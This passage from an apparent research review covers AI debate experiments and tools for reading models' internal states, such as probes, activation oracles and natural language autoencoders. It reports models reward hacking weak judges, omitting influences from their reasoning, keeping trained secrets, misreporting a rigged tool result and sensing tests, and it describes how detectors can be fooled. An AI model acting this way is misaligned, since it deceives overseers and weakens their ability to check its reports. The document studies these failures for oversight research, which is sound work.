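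Their reading of failed debates shows a lack of ability more directly. In eleven of twelve logic puzzles that the strongest judge got wrong, the mistake was the judge's own error of logic, which no further fact would have prevented. The judge often made these errors after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw. In one debate about common misconceptions, however, the judge could not have decided without a confirmed fact from outside the debate.

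### When a critic helps

By May 2026 there was better evidence that debate can help with a purely computational gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and showed the judge both the problem and the proposed answer. One AI, the proposer, wrote the answer and defended it, and another, the critic, could agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

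The judges' scores are macro-F1 values from 0 to 100, which average how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The solving rates in the table show how often each model solved the problems alone.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solving rates | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
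| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |

The first change falls to +7.3 with simpler instructions, which is still a clear gain. The last two changes could easily be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairs that benefited from a critic from those that didn't. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and tended to repeat its opinion as if it were testimony. A large difference in solving ability did not explain the benefit, since the first and fourth pairs have almost the same difference and only the first benefited.

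When debate worked, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique could give most of the benefit using fewer resources. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish their two conditions as a general rule.

The second condition causes a problem when the judge lacks information. If a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, the judge can check this by working through the program with one. But if the critic says that the instrument really showed 0.07, a judge without the log cannot check the claim and can only treat it as testimony.

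### People with mistaken beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study, the human judges lacked knowledge of general facts rather than access to a text. The debates concerned ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. The share of all participants who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

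The participants had no way to check what the debaters said, so this result is encouraging for cases where judges lack facts. But they had general knowledge, which can make one account more plausible than another. The debaters may also have been bad at lying, because their developers had trained them to be truthful.

The result is less impressive as evidence that such a judge can be trusted. After the debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but their final answers may have been not much more accurate than chance.

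AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The study suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary what the judges knew, and the human and AI judges differed in many other ways.

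A single persuasive AI can mislead people who have no firm view. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when people started with low confidence. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence offers limited protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

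### Training with debate

In all but one of these experiments, the debaters were already trained. Researchers originally hoped to use debate during training, with the judge's verdict as the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to competition-style mathematics problems. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether the final answer was right. The judge saw the whole problem and solution, so the gap was computational. The experimenters had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

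Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it got more reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than they did without a critic.

The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

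$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain, and the stability probably matters more. When nobody knows the correct answers, developers cannot see the accuracy peak, and so cannot stop training there.

Debate training created a new way to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also cut off explanations that might have helped. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions also improved, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference to the easier problems in that study, most of which its model could solve before training. Both experiments suggest that a critic will exploit a weak judge unless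 something restrains it.

### Is hidden text a fair stand-in?

Researchers disagree about how much an experiment with a hidden story reveals about overseeing AI systems more capable than people. Michael and colleagues argue that it is a reasonable model of such oversight because language models draw on far more information than any one person has, so people will have to judge debates about things they do not know. Hiding a story from the judge easily recreates that situation with a question whose right answer is known. The story is also too long to fit into the debate, as the evidence on a hard scientific question would be.

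Kenton and colleagues object that the judge's handicap is artificial, since future AI systems will probably surpass people in skill as well as knowledge. They also doubt that overseers of such systems will usually have a tool as convenient as a quotation checker. Elasky and colleagues add that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

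Researchers who run debates with the story hidden from the judge accept much of this. Khan and colleagues say that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information, and that stronger models may know things that no tool can easily cite or verify. Michael and colleagues add that some knowledge may have no short explanation. For example, a debater with the tablet inspector's skill would have no passage to quote.

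The dispute seems easier to resolve once it is clear which real task the experiment represents. Suppose an AI has read ten thousand pages of trustworthy maintenance records, and its overseer can open any page but has only an afternoon. Debaters can quote the lines that matter, and the overseer can confirm each one in seconds. The hidden-story results bear directly on this case, and they are encouraging. Withholding the story from the judge is a good model of an overseer who can query a text but lacks the time to read it all, which is close to the case that the debate theorem covers.

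Experiments that hide a story from the judge are a much worse model of an overseer who has no record to consult, or who has every record but cannot follow the reasoning. The failures on logic puzzles show that a judge can hear the correct objection and still get the answer wrong.

### An experiment that would separate the gaps

None of these studies varies missing facts, judging ability and the means of checking claims separately. The contrast between the studies that gave judges the story and those that withheld it is suggestive, but the later studies, which withheld it, also allowed more rounds and let the judge ask questions. Michael and colleagues give both differences as possible reasons for their better results.

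A cleaner experiment could use drug shipments. Each case would have a record of 500 temperature readings and a written rule for deciding whether the shipment has spoiled. The rule would be complicated enough that a weak judge often misapplies it. The debaters would always have the full record and be the same model, which avoids the difficulty with GPQA. The experimenters would train them to win and let them invent readings.

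The experimenters would then vary three things about the judge independently: whether it has the record, whether it is a strong or a weak model, and whether it has a tool that returns the true value of any reading a debater cites. The table shows what a gain from debate would mean in each of the eight combinations.

| Judge has the record | Judge has the tool | What a gain from debate would reflect |
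|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Help with applying the rule and finding the readings that matter |
| Yes | Yes | Mainly help with applying the rule, since the tool saves searching |
| No | Yes | Facts that the judge lacked and could confirm, along with help in using them |
| No | No | Mistakes by debaters who could have lied better |

If debate helps mainly by supplying facts the judge lacks, even a strong judge should gain a lot in the third row. If it helps mainly by making up for weak reasoning, weak judges should gain more than strong ones in the first two rows. Any gain in the last row should shrink as the debaters get better at lying, because the judge there has nothing to check their claims against.

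The experiment would also need a group of judges who read two independent consultants, to separate the effect of rebuttal from the effect of hearing both sides, and a group who work alone. Testing each of the eight combinations with debate, with consultants and with no help gives 24 conditions. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy requires about 290 judgements per condition, or roughly 7,000 in all. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements from people, so the experiment is feasible with human judges and cheap with AI judges.

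## Reading what an AI knows from its reasoning and internal states

If an AI misreports a reading and the overseer has no record to check, the AI's internal state may hold the only remaining trace of that reading, and the overseer may be able to examine it. The two-worlds argument about the drug batch no longer applies if this state differs between the two worlds and the overseer can tell what the difference means.

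A model's internal state consists of activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed, activations change with the input. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is easier for an overseer to read than activations. Researchers have tried several ways of using both.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the overseer must trust |
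|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes before its answer | Steps in ordinary language | The text includes what influenced the answer |
| Probe | Activations | A score for one fixed question | The score follows the fact, not something that usually accompanies it |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer in words | The answer comes from the activations, not from the oracle's own knowledge |
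| Natural language autoencoder | The activations at one point in a text | A description in words | The particular claims in the description are true |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | A task and a description of a better evaluator | The model's answer | The model can apply a description it never met in training |

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning sometimes supplies the fact an overseer is missing, as when Epoch AI's transcripts showed that two models knew their repeated runs would inflate their scores. An omission is harder to interpret. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and examined the cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would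 have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

The rates are lower for ordinary questions. In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models to compare two things, then repeated the question with the two things swapped. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a new justification for each, probably did not get its answers from the justifications. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This method catches only omissions that lead to a contradiction, so the true rates may be higher.

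Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a small test of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model always gave an odd number when asked for a random one. After they added a formula rewarding even numbers to its instructions, it almost always gave an even number instead and never mentioned the reward. They caution that small changes to the prompt alter this behaviour.

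If a model's reasoning mentions an influence, that is fairly good evidence that the influence was present, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it was absent.

### Probes and quirky models

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that turns activations into a score. Developers normally fit one to labelled examples, which requires knowing the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They took yes-or-no questions, completed each with "yes" and with "no", and recorded the activations for both versions. Then they searched for a probe whose scores $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the two versions made this penalty small:

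$$\big(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first part is low if the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its opposite should. The second part is low if the smaller score is close to 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

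Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a penalty of 0.01, so the search cannot distinguish truth from its opposite. More seriously, it cannot distinguish truth from anything else that is consistent. What a well-informed person would believe about the vault is as consistent as what is in it, so a probe that tracks the human simulator's answers can score as well as one that tracks the honest reporter's. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary yes-or-no features can satisfy the conditions. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the search often found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. Burns replied that a model may contain only a handful of features that behave like truth, in which case a little extra evidence could be enough to identify the right one. That would help considerably, but overseers would still need a source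 for the extra evidence.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They fitted probes on prompts without Bob and tested them on prompts with him. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than any used to fit them. If the AUROC were 0.9 without Bob and 0.5 with him, recovering 89% of the gap would mean about 0.86.

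The result on harder questions matters most because it resembles the situation of an overseer who can label only the easy cases. But these models were trained to give the right answer to most prompts and the wrong answer to Bob's, which encouraged them to represent both internally. A model that learned to tell evaluators what they want to hear might not represent the right answer in a way that is as easy to read.

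Fabien Roger and colleagues studied a setup closer to the vault example in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They built four text datasets with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some cases all the measurements were positive because the outcome had happened, and in others because something had tampered with them. The task was to tell these cases apart without labels for the tampering. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but left plenty of room for improvement.

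### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction, and the third tailored its advice to a man or to a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

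The auditor did better when it could also see the results of tools that read the model's activations. The same tools gave almost no help when applied to the original model, before it learned the secret, so they were detecting something the training had added. Cywiński and colleagues got better results with a much cruder method, in which they wrote the opening of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This and a similar method revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

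Their explanation for the internal tools' weaker results is that a model asked outright for its secret can refuse without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The same problem applies to every method that reads internal states. When an inspector asks the drug AI about yesterday's batch, the figure 0.07 may play no part in the state the inspector reads. It is better to read the state while the AI is using the fact.

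Training can also make secrets too easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model on little besides the secret. This affected the activations so strongly that the tools that read internal states looked unrealistically good on the secret-word models. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

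### Putting questions to activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations, whereas a probe answers only one. The activations take the place of some of the words in the oracle's prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

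The oracles did well on the secret-keeping models, even though none of this training involved models with secrets. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read internal states, and scored 59% on the encoded instructions, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, they at least matched the best methods without internal access. Overseers also need less expertise to use an oracle, because they can ask it a single question instead of tuning a procedure for each task.

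But the oracle is wrong 79% of the time, and its tone doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Its training did not teach it to express uncertainty, so it often guesses. For the more everyday task of detecting when a model has made something up, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues noticed that simple prompting already worked well.

### Whether the tool reads the model or the text

An activation reader may answer correctly without using anything specific to the model under study. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether activation readers give an overseer who already has the input text any further information, which is nearly the same as asking whether they close an informational gap.

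Li and colleagues first used a standard test in which the target model reads a text mentioning, for example, the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency from the target model's activations. With one model, a trained reader averaged 64% accuracy. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question. With a second model, the text and question alone gave 68%, compared with 61% for the reader. They then trained a program to reconstruct the text from the activations and had a model answer from the reconstruction. This again gave 64%, so a reader could pass the test by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge.

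For a stricter test, they trained the target model on facts about the attributes of invented people, which the reader had never seen. When the target processed one of these people's names, the reader scored zero on every attribute. Then they trained the reader, but not the target, on the facts. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but this one gave the answer from its own training for between 12% and 45% of people, depending on the attribute. Guessing would account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader was also reporting its own knowledge as if it were the target's.

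The results for activation oracles partly answer the objection. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 invented people, each randomly assigned real favourite foods, sports and so on. An untrained reader was right about 5% of the time, while the full oracles were right about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never learned about these people, so some information must have come from the activations. They recovered little of what the target models knew, since those models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people when asked directly.

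*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a problem that makes the oracles hard to evaluate. How serious this is for an overseer depends on what she lacks. If she has the text but no time to read it, a tool that summarizes it is useful. If the AI received an instrument reading that she did not, she wants the tool to recover that input. But if she needs to know how the AI interpreted something they have both read, a tool that substitutes its own interpretation is no help.

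### Descriptions without a question

The wording of a question can bias an oracle's answer. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by describing an activation without being asked a question. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together, rewarding descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. For three Claude models, their reconstructions had 60% to 80% less error than guessing the average activation every time. The method needs no human labels, which makes it attractive for facts that people do not know.

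A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The gap between the model and a reader is computational for the answer, which the reader can check by doing the arithmetic, and informational for what the tool returned, which the reader can learn from the tool's output. Descriptions of the model's internal states suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the problem and relied on that result. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this explanation.

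A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal states at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description indicated such a suspicion. More than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

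Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check these figures against what the model took to be true, so they tested whether the rate changed as expected. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a direction associated with being tested, fell when they pushed the other way, and tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. These results support comparisons between evaluations but not the absolute numbers. On a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because 50 points sampled from a long response can easily miss the relevant passage.

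In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested for knowledge that a model has but cannot readily report. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of an old book, or the first language of someone who had written an essay in a second language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. So it had picked up clues from the text that it couldn't use when asked directly.

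The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did far better than either. The text contained everything needed, and Qwen3-8B mostly lacked the skill to turn it into an answer. The result is therefore good evidence that descriptions can bring out inferences an AI has made but not reported, which an overseer less capable than the AI would want. It is not evidence that descriptions can supply a fact missing from the text.

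### Fluent descriptions with false details

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, when a passage is about Korean historical records, a description might name a king or a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring points in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

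*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) explains why more training may not help. A description passes the reconstruction test if it contains enough to rebuild the activation, so training does not penalize false additions that leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. If "the reading was 0.02" and "the reading was 0.07" led the reconstructor to the same numbers, training would not favor either one.

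*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this effect by having a monitoring model score the original description of an activation against rivals. The original won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of the time against fluent copies of itself with one, two or four claims falsified, when guessing would give 50%. The test is therefore excellent at showing which activation a description belongs to but poor at showing whether a given sentence in it is true, which is what an inspector needs in order to tell whether a reading was 0.02 or 0.07.

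Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Longer training of this kind made the descriptions vague. The method also works only for claims that someone can check against the text. It is unknown whether improving the accuracy of those claims also improves the accuracy of claims about what the model has concluded.

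Another test is whether internal tools help anyone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from real conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which do not fit how it uses them. When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

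They then asked another model to predict, from the original conversation, whether an edit would change the behaviour. Adding an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that breaks activations into labelled features made no difference. On Gemma's 1,294 test cases, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting they tried. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

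Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also doubted that the tools were finding causes nobody would have thought of. For each of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the help of descriptions, they told two older models what had happened and asked for likely causes. The published explanation was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour. One of the four was answering English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had traced this to faulty training data, and finding that data confirmed the explanation.

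The negative result on prediction has limits. The tools could only read activations, not alter them, and editing a prompt may have effects that no reading of the original activations could reveal. The tests also used behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can expose. Finding a hidden fact is a different task, and the same kinds of tool do help with it on models with planted secrets.

### Training for an evaluator who sees more

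Harris and colleagues reduced a model's agreement with wrong sums through evaluation-conditioned training, which does not act on the model's activations directly. The hope is that a model asked to satisfy a better evaluator will use knowledge it would not use for a weaker one.

In their other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted answers, each labelled with one of four editorial positions from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then gave it the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An automated grader judged 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels undid only some of the damage from the biased data.

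A drug manufacturer could try something similar by labelling some examples "the inspector sees only the report" and others "the inspector sees the log", then asking the AI for answers suited to an inspector who sees everything. Nobody has yet tested the method on facts hidden from the evaluator. An AI could learn what each type of inspector tends to accept and extend that pattern, which would make it a better-informed human simulator.

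### When nobody can check the answer

In every experiment with a score, the experimenters knew the answer. They chose the secret words, planted the hints and knew which sums were wrong. They needed known answers to score the tools, but the experiments therefore don't show whether the tools work on facts that nobody can check.

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a method for finding what a model knows can rely on answers that are already known. It reports finding the right answer in a model's activations 84.7% of the time on average, 6.2 points more than Burns's method. But the procedure takes the correct answer as an input, strengthens internal features that make that answer more likely, and then records that the model gives it. Given a wrong answer, it would look for features that favour that one instead. An overseer who didn't know the answer could not run it.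 The paper also has errors that make its results best left out of account. The figures in its results table average 83.4%, with a lead of 9.4 points, which doesn't match the text, and it wrongly credits both the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and Burns's method to Mallen and colleagues.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues give the most reasonable defence of tests with known answers. People most need these tools where no other method can check them, so any test has to use a substitute case where the answer is known. Failure on that test is a reason to trust a tool less in the harder case, while success justifies somewhat more trust, depending on how similar the cases are. A secret that developers planted in an afternoon of training may be represented in the activations quite differently from something a model learned over months, a concern Cywiński and colleagues raise about their own models.

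Some philosophers question whether language models have beliefs for these tools to find. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that probes of the kind Burns proposed, and others fitted to labelled statements, could fail on sentences that simply added "not". A quantity that tracks the truth of "the batch is clean" but not of "the batch is not clean" is a poor candidate for a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann still consider it open to investigation whether language models have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true may well help a model predict text.

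In later work Herrmann and Levinstein proposed that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model. Experimenters can test whether the model uses a state by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt the activation from the edited description and put the difference back into the model. When the intervention was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the description had captured, at least roughly, something the model was using. But a planned rhyme concerns only the model's own output, whereas the accuracy of a belief about contamination depends on the state of the batch.

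An overseer doesn't need a theory of belief if some quantity inside the AI reliably rises when batches are contaminated. The overseer must then also assume that the tool for reading that quantity is reliable, and confirming this requires batches whose condition someone knows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 laboratory reports conceal a failed test, and a tool flags 8 of those 10 along with 5% of the honest reports. The tool flags about 58 reports, of which 8 (14%) conceal a failed test.

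If the logs still exist, the tool lets the inspector catch most of the concealment by opening 58 logs instead of 1,000, and each opened log shows whether the tool was right. If the logs are gone, a flag raises the chance of concealment from 1% to 14%, assuming the tool works as well on real concealment as it did on the test examples. That assumption becomes especially doubtful if the developers respond to flags by training the AI until the flags stop. The AI might have stopped concealing failed tests, or its activations might have changed so that the tool no longer detects the concealment, and the inspector couldn't tell which from the absence of flags.
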